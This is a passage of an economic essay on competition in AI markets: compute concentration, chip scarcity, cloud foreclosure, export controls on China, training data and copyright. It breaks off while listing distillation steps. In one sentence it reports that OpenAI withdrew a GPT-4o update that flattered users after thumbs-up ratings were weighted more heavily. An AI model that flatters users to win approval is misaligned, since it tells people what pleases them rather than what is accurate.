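The five largest American technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. That forecast was too low, as by late October *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the plans of five companies at up to $828 billion for the year.

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Some of this money is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But most labs cannot afford to own infrastructure on this scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, less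 than a twentieth of the four companies' total.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These estimates are based on company accounts and analysts' reports and miss some chips, so the rise is more reliable than the exact figures.

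OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing capacity they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the newer cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceX's lab 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

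Epoch AI calculates that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest went to other cloud customers and to products such as the systems that choose advertisements for Google and Meta. The world therefore has enough computing power for another frontier lab, if that lab could outbid these users or the owners wanted it as a customer.

### How scarcity becomes market power

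In a shortage, a seller can raise its price until everyone willing to pay it can buy, or keep the price and choose its customers. Suppose Nvidia can supply 100,000 chips, but customers want 150,000 at $30,000 each. If it keeps that price, it has to decide which orders to leave unfilled. A cloud company considering buying a tenth of its chips from AMD may then worry about losing its place in the queue. Nvidia doesn't need to threaten anyone, so a court would have no contract to strike down. Competitors have complained that customers fear this, while Nvidia says it allocates chips fairly.

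Even the richest buyers have to wait for capacity. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered.

Nvidia's favoured customers are not always its biggest. Four or five companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and some of them design competing chips. Nvidia gains if newer, smaller cloud companies, which have no chips of their own, take business from these rivals. Its latest system, Vera Rubin, is already shipping to two of these smaller companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, as well as to Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So a chip seller with market power may make the cloud market more competitive to protect its position in chips.

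Long-term orders can also limit competition further up the supply chain. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. If Nvidia books 70 of every 100 units of packaging that TSMC can supply, its competitors can't sell more than 30 units between them, even if their chips are better.

Whether such orders exclude competitors or prepare for growth depends on how far they exceed what Nvidia needs. Nvidia expects sales of up to $428 billion this financial year and 75 per cent growth in the next (Martin, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*). At a 72 per cent margin, next year's products would cost about $210 billion to make, so the commitments cover nearly two years of production. This is a long time, but memory makers and foundries also want firm orders before they build factories. By ordering early, Nvidia may reduce its competitors' supply this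 year but increase everyone's supply in three years.

### When a cloud company would favour its own lab

Vertical integration can give a company an advantage without any anticompetitive conduct. Suppose an accelerator costs $7,500 to make and Nvidia sells it for $30,000. A cloud company that buys it must recover $30,000 plus a profit from the labs that rent it. Google designs its own chips, so it can give Google DeepMind the same computing power at closer to the cost of production, although Broadcom, which helps design the chips, and TSMC also earn a profit. Google can then charge less for its models, which benefits its customers but leaves labs that must rent at a disadvantage that no antitrust case would remove.

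Google also rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through lower prices, earlier access to compute, bundling or technical integration. Economists call this foreclosure. To see when foreclosure would be profitable, suppose a lab rents chips from a cloud company for $10 billion a year and uses them to sell $16 billion of model services. The cloud company owns a tenth of that lab and also has a lab of its own. It is considering refusing to renew the lease.

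If chips are plentiful, the tenant moves to another cloud and keeps its customers, so the cloud company loses up to $10 billion in rent and gains nothing.

If chips are scarce, the calculation changes:

1. The tenant can't find chips elsewhere, so it loses its $16 billion of sales. Suppose a quarter of its customers, worth $4 billion, switch to the cloud company's own models.
2. To serve them, the cloud company needs a quarter of the chips, which it could have rented out for $2.5 billion. It gains $1.5 billion.
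3. Other companies in the queue rent the remaining chips for $7.5 billion, so the cloud company loses nothing on those.
4. The tenant has lost the $6 billion it earned above its rent. The cloud company owns a tenth of the tenant, so its share of that loss is $0.6 billion.

The refusal earns $0.9 billion. More generally, if *S* is the tenant's sales, *R* its rent, *d* the share of its customers who switch to the cloud company's models and *s* the cloud company's stake, the gain is

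(*d* − *s*)(*S* − *R*)

During a shortage, cutting off a rival lab is profitable only if *d*, the share of the rival's lost sales that goes to the cloud company's own models, is larger than *s*, the cloud company's stake in the rival. Google owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic, so it would gain if more than 13.4 per cent of Anthropic's lost sales went to Gemini. That is plausible, because only three labs sell the strongest models. Amazon's stake is slightly larger and its own models are weaker, so few of Anthropic's customers would be likely to switch to them. Amazon also earns money by selling Anthropic's models through its cloud. On these figures, Amazon would lose by cutting Anthropic off.

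The formula leaves out the cloud company's other customers, who would see how it had treated a rival lab and might sign with a competitor next time. A lab with a long contract could also sue. An outright refusal to supply is therefore less likely than subtler favouritism, such as giving the in-house lab the newest chips six months early. The available evidence points away from a systematic squeeze. Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with gigawatts of capacity, and SpaceX rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google while training models that compete with theirs.

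If a cloud company refused to serve a tenant, the tenant would have little recourse under American law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with, and treated earlier contrary rulings as narrow exceptions. The Court reasoned that a company has less reason to build infrastructure if it must share it with rivals. Stiglitz's complaint that the law has narrowed fits this situation better than his complaint about lax enforcement, because even a determined agency would have to overcome *Trinko* in court.

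### What weakens the owners' control

Several of Nvidia's largest customers are trying to rely on it less. Google's eighth generation of chips has one version for training models and another for running them, and Google now sells chips to other companies for their own data centres. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from these agreements in 2027, according to its quarterly report as quoted by The Primer Desk. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, and Huxiu counts about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. Many of these designs are for inference (running a finished model), where Nvidia's software matters less than in training.

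Nvidia hasn't lost much business to its rivals yet. AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion, but Nvidia's latest figure was $107.6 billion. Nvidia's hold on inference has recently grown, according to *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026). Google's chips are the most serious threat, but if they succeed, labs may depend less on Nvidia and more on Google, which competes with them directly.

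New cloud companies are growing faster than the old ones. Nvidia's sales to customers other than the largest cloud and internet companies rose 195 per cent in a year. The largest companies' share of its data-centre revenue, calculated from its figures, fell from 69 per cent to 56 per cent. Their share of the world's computing power may therefore have stopped rising. But this fall in share may exaggerate the newcomers' independence, since Microsoft and Meta rent from some of them, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

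Renting compute by the month helps new labs because it turns a sunk cost, the barrier to entry in Stiglitz's 1987 model, into a running cost that a lab can stop paying if it fails. But frontier labs don't rent this way. OpenAI mostly uses long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments however much it uses. Commitments like these are sunk costs because the lab can't escape them, even if another company owns the data centre.

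Chips also lose their value quickly, which limits how long a company can benefit from past investment. Epoch AI has found that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each built a site that held the record. SpaceX's Colossus 1 held it in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about eleven times as many, and Anthropic now uses the older site. A company that started buying chips today would be at little disadvantage for starting late, provided it could get the chips.

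Cheaper training methods weaken the owners' control less, because the leaders spend the savings on better models.

### China under export controls

A government can do more than any company to influence who gets compute, as China's case shows. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. Companies in China owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share has been falling.

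In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could draw. Blurred fan blades and water vapour over the towers showed which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales at the time to estimate which of its chips were inside.

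The result was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2, and the top of the range would be about an eighth.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power draw of the site's computers at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's whole fleet drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. China can partly make up for this by building power stations quickly, which Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe as its main strength. But more electricity can't replace chips that nobody will sell to China. Construction is not the main obstacle either, since Horinger took only 20 months from land clearing to its first working building.

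Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, and each of Huawei's latest chips does roughly a seventh as much work as Nvidia's B300. Overall, Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's foundry, SMIC, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and Chinese versions probably won't arrive until after 2030. The gap is even wider in memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

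Chinese labs get round the shortage partly by renting chips abroad. They rent about a million H100-equivalents, roughly twelve times what Horinger holds, and may rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews (2026) in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In November 2026 the American government and labs moved against this rental, chip smuggling and the copying of American models, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, who puts the American lead at up to nine months. A lab can therefore stay within a year of the frontier with much less compute than the leaders, although the 5 per cent figure understates what Chinese labs have used because it leaves out rented and smuggled chips.

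Shutting out the dominant supplier also opened the Chinese market to others. Domestic chips passed 50 per cent of sales in China in 2026, but Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Huawei gained customers because they could not get better chips. An antitrust remedy that opened Nvidia's software to competing chips would be more likely to increase competition without leaving customers with worse chips.

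A change of policy could undo much of this. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, letting China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A merger decision could not shift that much computing power in a year.

### Where antitrust enforcement could have mattered

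ASML's monopoly comes mostly from invention. It bought an American competitor, Silicon Valley Group, in 2001, and a stricter authority might have objected. But its main rivals, Nikon and Canon, stayed independent and still failed to bring an extreme ultraviolet machine to market. TSMC gained its lead through scale, manufacturing skill and support from Taiwan's government, which helped found it.

The memory chip industry became concentrated despite strict antitrust enforcement. The Justice Department brought criminal cases against manufacturers that had fixed prices around 2000, and Samsung agreed to a $300 million fine in 2005. Heavy losses later drove Germany's Qimonda and Japan's Elpida into bankruptcy, and Micron bought Elpida. High fixed costs and sharp price swings left three large companies in an industry that once had many.

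Nvidia's position is more mixed. It began building CUDA, its programming system, in the 2000s, long before AI made it valuable, which was a good bet rather than an abuse. In 2020, after regulators cleared the deal, it bought Mellanox, whose fast networking equipment now links its chips. Nvidia sells Vera Rubin as a rack of 72 chips wired together. The design improves performance but makes it harder for customers to combine Nvidia's processors with another company's network. If Nvidia gave better prices or earlier delivery to customers who bought the whole system, that would be tying in roughly the sense that Stiglitz criticised in Microsoft's case. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers download most open-weight models, raises the same concern about software.

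Antitrust matters least at the electricity layer, since utilities are often legal monopolies and public officials approve their plans. A faster queue for grid connections would probably help new data-centre companies more than any antitrust lawsuit.

Enforcement could do the most in cloud computing, starting with the minimum-payment contracts. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon add up to at least $231 billion. Until Anthropic reaches the minimums, it pays nothing extra for another hour of computing under these contracts, so a new cloud company competing for that business would have to beat a price of zero.

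The same contracts finance data centres that might not otherwise exist, and Anthropic's need for compute has grown so fast that it also buys from SpaceX. An authority would therefore have to ask how much of a lab's demand the contracts cover, and for how long. If they covered nearly all of it for ten years, they could shut out new cloud companies as effectively as an exclusive deal.

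## Data: whether users and archives protect incumbents

Data is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one lab's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Every lab can train on the same book at once, whereas the owner of scarce chips has to choose whom to serve, because a chip training one lab's model cannot train a rival's at the same time. Data can therefore protect a leading lab only if other labs cannot get the same data or a good substitute.

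### Four kinds of training data

| Kind of data | Example | Who holds it | What could keep a rival from using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Encyclopaedias, forums, open-source code | Anyone who copies it | Blocked crawlers, copyright |
| Licensed archives | Newspaper back issues, scientific journals | Publishers and platforms | The price, or an exclusive licence |
| Interaction records | Chats, corrections, accepted code edits | The company that runs the product | Privacy rules, or the company's refusal to sell |
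| Reinforcement-learning environments | A copy of a shopping site where an agent practises ordering | Labs and specialist suppliers | Secrecy, or an exclusive purchase |

Public web text is the cheapest kind of data. Labs copy it with programs called crawlers, and the non-profit Common Crawl gives away an archive of billions of pages. Many website owners now block AI crawlers, but few can block Google's search crawler without losing readers they need. Google also uses the pages it collects this way for the AI answers in its search results. A new lab without a search engine lacks this leverage over publishers. Judge Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, declined to make Google give publishers more choice over how it uses their content, because he saw no link to the conduct he had found illegal.

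Archives cost more. Google reportedly pays the forum site Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Reddit sells the same posts to OpenAI, so neither lab has exclusive access to them.

A company that runs a product gets its users' interaction records for free, while other companies have to buy them. Huxiu reported in November 2026 that sellers in China quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task.

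Models practice in reinforcement-learning environments, which consist of simulated software, a set of tasks, and a program that checks whether the model completed them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted more than 35 companies selling environments. A copy of a website such as Uber Eats often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 500 sites would cost $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. A frontier lab spends much more on environments in total. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year, about a quarter of what it spent on research and training compute in 2025.

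### The data feedback loop

The fear that data will entrench the leaders rests mostly on interaction records, because using a product creates them. The OECD worries about a feedback loop in which a lab's users leave records of what they asked for and whether the answer helped, the lab trains on those records, and the better model attracts more users. Whether the gains keep growing depends on the strength of two links. Suppose that 1 per cent more users make a model *a* per cent better, and that a model 1 per cent better attracts *b* per cent more users. A lab that gains 10 per cent more users then gains another 10*ab* per cent from the first pass through the loop, 10(*ab*)² per cent from the second, and so on. If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 4, then *ab* is 0.2, and the total gain levels off at 12.5 per cent. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is still 4, then *ab* is 1.2, so each gain is larger than the one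 before and the market tips towards one lab.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models competition between firms that learn from their customers' data. In across-user learning, one customer's data improve the product for everyone, as when a map app predicts traffic from its drivers' phones. In within-user learning, the data improve the product only for the customer who produced them, as when a thermostat learns one family's bedtime.

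*Is knowledge power?* explains that learning from data gives a lasting advantage only if the returns don't flatten quickly. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly, so Nest, which made the first ones, soon faced strong competitors. A driver-assistance system needs moderate use to reach 90 per cent accuracy and vastly more to reach 99.99 per cent, but drivers can't rely on it without that extra accuracy. A large stock of data is therefore most valuable where rare cases matter.

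Rivals must also be unable to copy the improvement or buy similar data. Speech-recognition software once had to learn each speaker's voice, and the market leader had an advantage. Public collections of recordings then let hundreds of companies offer software that worked for new speakers without first learning their voices. Customers must also find it hard to leave. Within-user learning helps a firm keep existing customers but not win new ones, so a firm is in the strongest position when it learns both within and across users.

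A small firm with a better algorithm may still beat a large one, because it learns more from each new customer and can afford to charge less. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, find that a developer that already leads has a similar motive to charge less. A low early fee encourages a business to use the developer's model. That use builds up learning specific to the model, which makes the business easier to keep when a rival arrives. A price below cost may therefore be an investment in data, an attempt to drive out rivals, or both, and a court applying the recoupment test that Stiglitz criticises would struggle to tell which.

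### Evidence from search engines

Researchers have measured the loop best in web search, where each click gives the search engine evidence of which result was useful. Mehta found that users enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93 per cent appeared only on Google. Google's share alone would make that figure high, because a phrase that one person types once has about a nine in ten chance of going to Google.

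Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same queries using different fractions of its click data, from all of it down to a thousandth. Human assessors rated the results without knowing their source. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20 per cent of Cliqz's data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare queries, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all its data, and Google was much better. Rare queries made up 74 per cent of the traffic.

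*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) finds less cause for worry in the case of a larger competitor, Bing. Using Bing's internal records, it estimates that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a standard measure of relevance, from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. If Google has about nine times as much data as Bing, a ninefold increase in data improves results by 5.5 per cent, so *a* is about 0.025 and the loop would run away only if *b* exceeded 40. When the researchers scrambled Bing's rankings for some users, Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. They call their estimate of the returns to data speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion.

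The two studies are consistent if data matter most to the smallest firms. Cliqz saw its rare queries about once a week, so each extra click helps it far more than it helps Bing. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a smaller Chinese search engine that used the market leader's data. When the researchers cut off that data, clicks on the smaller engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6 per cent, a noticeable but survivable loss.

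Habit protected Google more than data did. Allcott and colleagues offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted kept using it once they were free to switch back. Almost all users who had to choose a search engine without first trying Bing stayed with Google. The researchers estimate that Bing's share of desktop search would rise from 11 to 24 per cent if users paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good Bing was.

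### Whether reinforcement learning made users unimportant

Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI has a strong feedback loop from user data. They accept that training on users' chats improves a model somewhat, but think the gains shrink and eventually turn negative. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. Giving more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the flattery.

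Goldstein and Salib conclude that user data are "to a first approximation, irrelevant". Their main argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a hard problem many times and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. A lab can write mathematics problems with checkable answers without any customers. Progress then depends on how well engineers design problems, environments and rewards.

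Labs now spend heavily on data that don't come from users. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors and other experts to write tasks and grade answers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from model developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026). Its customers include the three leading labs and newer ones such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Chinese labs buy from American data companies too, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) puts the six largest Chinese labs' spending at about $500 million a year. The start-up Prime Intellect gives away software for training models on tasks of this kind.

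A dominant lab would find it hard to cut rivals off from these suppliers. In 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, at the time a leading data company. Google and OpenAI then moved work elsewhere, and competitors such as Surge quickly took it on. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, and a rival can hire experts too. The main risk is that labs will buy data on exclusive terms, which Huxiu reports has begun in China.

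User data still matters, because reinforcement learning has made some of it more valuable. A programmer's session with a coding agent records a real problem, the agent's attempt, and whether the programmer kept, edited or discarded the code. That is most of what a reinforcement learning environment needs. The coding tool Cursor reported in September 2025 that it retrained its autocomplete model several times a day using data on which suggestions users accepted. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on people's chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. It risked annoying customers by doing so, which suggests it considered the data useful.

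The prices in Huxiu's report support the same conclusion. The founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice about AI trends, and the friend suggested selling the app's user records instead. *Echo* (2026), a paper on training agents from users' refinements, makes the strongest claim, that professional use exposes an agent to rare requirements found nowhere on the internet and that the ability to learn from them will become the main barrier to entry. This matches what Klein and colleagues found for rare searches. But *Echo* does not measure the barrier, and the sales that Huxiu describes show that a lab without many users can buy some of the same records.

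Contracts also weaken the loop. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data by default, so some of the most valuable work never enters the loop.

OpenAI estimated its share of American chatbot use at about 85 per cent in December 2024 and Claude's at 3 per cent, according to Mehta. Anthropic's revenue nevertheless passed OpenAI's within eighteen months, which is rough evidence that chat data did not tip the market towards OpenAI. This evidence is weaker for coding, where Anthropic was strong early and may itself have benefited from a feedback loop between users and data. Usage data probably help most within a particular kind of work, so they may protect a leader in coding while giving it little advantage in medicine.

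### Personal agents and the cost of switching

A personal agent acts for its user, for instance by booking a restaurant or answering email. The large AI companies released agents for ordinary consumers in 2026. OpenAI's agent, Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune, December 2026). After a year, such an agent may have data on which airline its user avoids, which invoices to query and how to write to the user's mother.

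Within-user learning makes it harder to leave an assistant. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that switching to another could feel like "a cognitive amputation". That probably exaggerates the problem of losing an assistant's memory, since a user can ask it to write down what it remembers and then give the text to a competitor. Having to reconnect a dozen accounts and trust a new agent with a bank card may deter people more.

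Suppose that switching agents takes a user $100 worth of time and trouble. The current agent's owner can then charge up to $100 more than an equally good competitor before that user leaves. Companies that foresee this will spend up to $100 to win each user, for example by giving the service away. Early users benefit, but a company that wants ten million users may have to spend $1 billion before it earns anything back.

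Google, Microsoft and Meta can also reach people through products they already own. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026), a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, lists 29 Google products that Google's assistant can draw on or that steer users towards it, including Gmail, Calendar, Android and Chrome. Colville fears that one or a few agents will end up deciding what people buy and which news they see.

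Old archives may help these companies less than the list suggests. Hagiu and Wright describe x.ai, a start-up (unrelated to Elon Musk's lab) whose software scheduled meetings by email. Its founder said that Google, despite its calendars and messages, had no data on people negotiating with a software agent, because nobody had done it yet. Google's advantage in agents comes more from having permission to read users' mail and being the default on the phone. The search experiment suggests that defaults matter a great deal, because people who don't try a product rarely learn that they would like it.

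### Copyright and the price of entry

American law lets people copy protected works without permission if the copying is fair use, but courts have not settled whether training an AI model qualifies. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies, though one said that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The Rio Times describes these rulings in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

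A judge held that fair use allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought and train on the scans, but did not cover the pirated copies it had downloaded for a permanent library. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

The $1.5 billion was a penalty for piracy, so it is a poor guide to what books cost a lab that obeys the ruling. If buying and scanning a copy costs $20, the same 482,000 books cost about $10 million. The cost could be much higher if other courts required a licence. In 2024 HarperCollins offered to license some titles to an AI company for $5,000 each for three years, and at that price the books would cost $2.4 billion for three years.

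A settlement of this size is much harder for some companies to absorb than others. It equalled a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but only about eight days of its revenue by the third quarter of 2026. It was 28 times the revenue of the Chinese developer MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025.

Stiglitz wants AI companies to pay the people whose work they use, and told Columbia Business School that governments should enforce intellectual property law or rewrite it. His reasons are both moral and economic. In March he argued that unpaid copying leaves the news media less money and less reason to produce good information, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI's hunger for internet comments...*. Stiglitz and a student, Max Ventura, have extended to AI his 1980 paper with Sanford Grossman, which showed that nobody would pay to collect information if market prices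 revealed all of it.

But a payment that every developer must make is also a fixed cost, and Stiglitz's own work on sunk costs explains how such costs keep rivals out. Suppose that licences cost each lab $500 million a year. In the simple market described earlier, with $100 billion of spending and an entry cost of $1 billion, the number of labs the market can support would fall from ten to eight. In a race to improve quality with γ at 4, where each lab already spends billions, it would fall only from 3.7 to 3.6. Licensing would therefore barely reduce the number of frontier labs. It would do more harm to small developers and to those that give their models away.

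Paying creators a percentage of revenue could ease the conflict, because a newcomer with no sales would owe almost nothing. American music law has a partial precedent, since any musician may record a new version of a released song by paying a set rate per copy, without negotiating with the songwriter. Private deals like OpenAI's with News Corp favour developers with large budgets and legal departments. The competition laws that Stiglitz wants would help publishers get a fair price but would not by themselves make that price affordable to a start-up.

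### Where data markets resemble Stiglitz's platforms

Most AI data do not tie people to one company the way Windows tied software developers and users to Microsoft. A task that Mercor's lawyers write can train any lab's model, and a customer can use Claude and ChatGPT in the same afternoon. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* concludes from the trade in open and commercial data that access to data does not currently keep developers out. This argument is persuasive for web text, archives and environments, though a strict licensing rule would weaken it.

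Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, replies in effect that owning datasets matters less than controlling how people generate future data and who can access it. This describes personal agents well. If restaurants and shops start building their booking systems for the most popular agent, as programmers once wrote for Windows, agents would gain a true network effect on top of switching costs. Stiglitz's account of Microsoft would then fit closely, including the free product bundled with something the customer already has.

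Regulators could respond by forcing companies to share data, as a court has ordered Google to do with some of its search data, or by stopping them from combining data across their services. But Hagiu and Wright warn in *Data-enabled learning* that compulsory sharing can leave customers worse off, and a firm that must hand over what it learns has less reason to cut prices to attract users. Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, objects that bans on combining data conflict with how language models work. Rules on defaults and on access to email, calendars and payment accounts would avoid some of these problems, because they let users move without making a company give its data to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from such rules, since neither owns a phone operating system or a major email service.

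## Entry, imitation and prices among AI models

The number of companies developing language models has grown quickly, even though high training costs and scarce chips should discourage newcomers. The OECD counted 9 developers of models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Customers could choose from 22 text models at the start of that period and 453 at the end. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by nearly 80 per cent.

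### The AI economic frontier

The OECD's "AI economic frontier" is the best performance a customer can buy at each price. Suppose model A scores 60 on a set of tests and costs $10 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Model B scores 50 and costs $2, and model C scores 45 and costs $3. A and B are on the frontier, but C isn't, because B scores higher and costs less. If a new company releases a model that scores 61 and costs $2, A and B both drop off the frontier.

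The number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years. That number includes developers of cheap models such as B, so the rise is better evidence of competition for customers on a budget than of an increase in frontier labs.

The OECD's price index adjusts for quality, so it falls if a company improves a model without changing its price. Its 80 per cent fall over 27 months means the price of a given level of quality halved about once a year. Prices fell for every use the OECD examined, including coding.

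### Changes of leader

The lead among the strongest models changes often, but only between three companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the October scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, compared with 157 for a Gemini model released in early September. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the next month's *Epoch Brief*.

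The closest outsider is Moonshot AI with its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Whether a fourth company has reached the frontier can therefore depend on which of two respectable indices is used.

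Revenue has shifted even faster. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion, or 26 per cent of their combined total. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, which put Anthropic's share at about 63 per cent.

That comparison overstates Anthropic's share, because Anthropic records sales through partners at the full price the customer pays, while some competitors record only the part they keep. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned about this in the summer. But if the cloud companies kept a quarter of the 44 per cent of revenue that comes through their marketplaces, Anthropic's share would still be about 60 per cent, so the accounting difference does not explain the change of leader.

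Business customers evidently aren't tied to one lab. Anthropic had 950 customers worth more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and 11,900 by the time of its prospectus (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Most of its revenue comes from per-token charges (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). A company that pays by the token can move part of its work to another model without cancelling anything. Easy switching helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI, but it could also let Anthropic's customers move to rivals.

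### Why imitation is cheaper than invention

Fast following means matching a leader's capability some months later at much lower cost. Most of the saving comes from research the follower doesn't have to do. If a lab tries ten designs at $100 million each and one works, it has spent $1 billion. A follower that finds out which one worked can spend just $100 million. It may learn this from a published paper or a researcher it hires, and the existence of the leader's model proves that the goal is achievable.

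Waiting also makes computing cheaper, but a short delay saves less. If the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib say, a three-month delay saves about 23 per cent and a year's delay saves about 65 per cent.

Followers can also learn directly from the leader's model by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its simplest form, it works like this:

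1. The follower trains a base model of its own on ordinary text.
2. It writes, or has a model write, a large number of questions and tasks.
3. It sends them to the stronger model through the ordinary paid service and saves the answers.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers, often after discarding the ones that fail a check.

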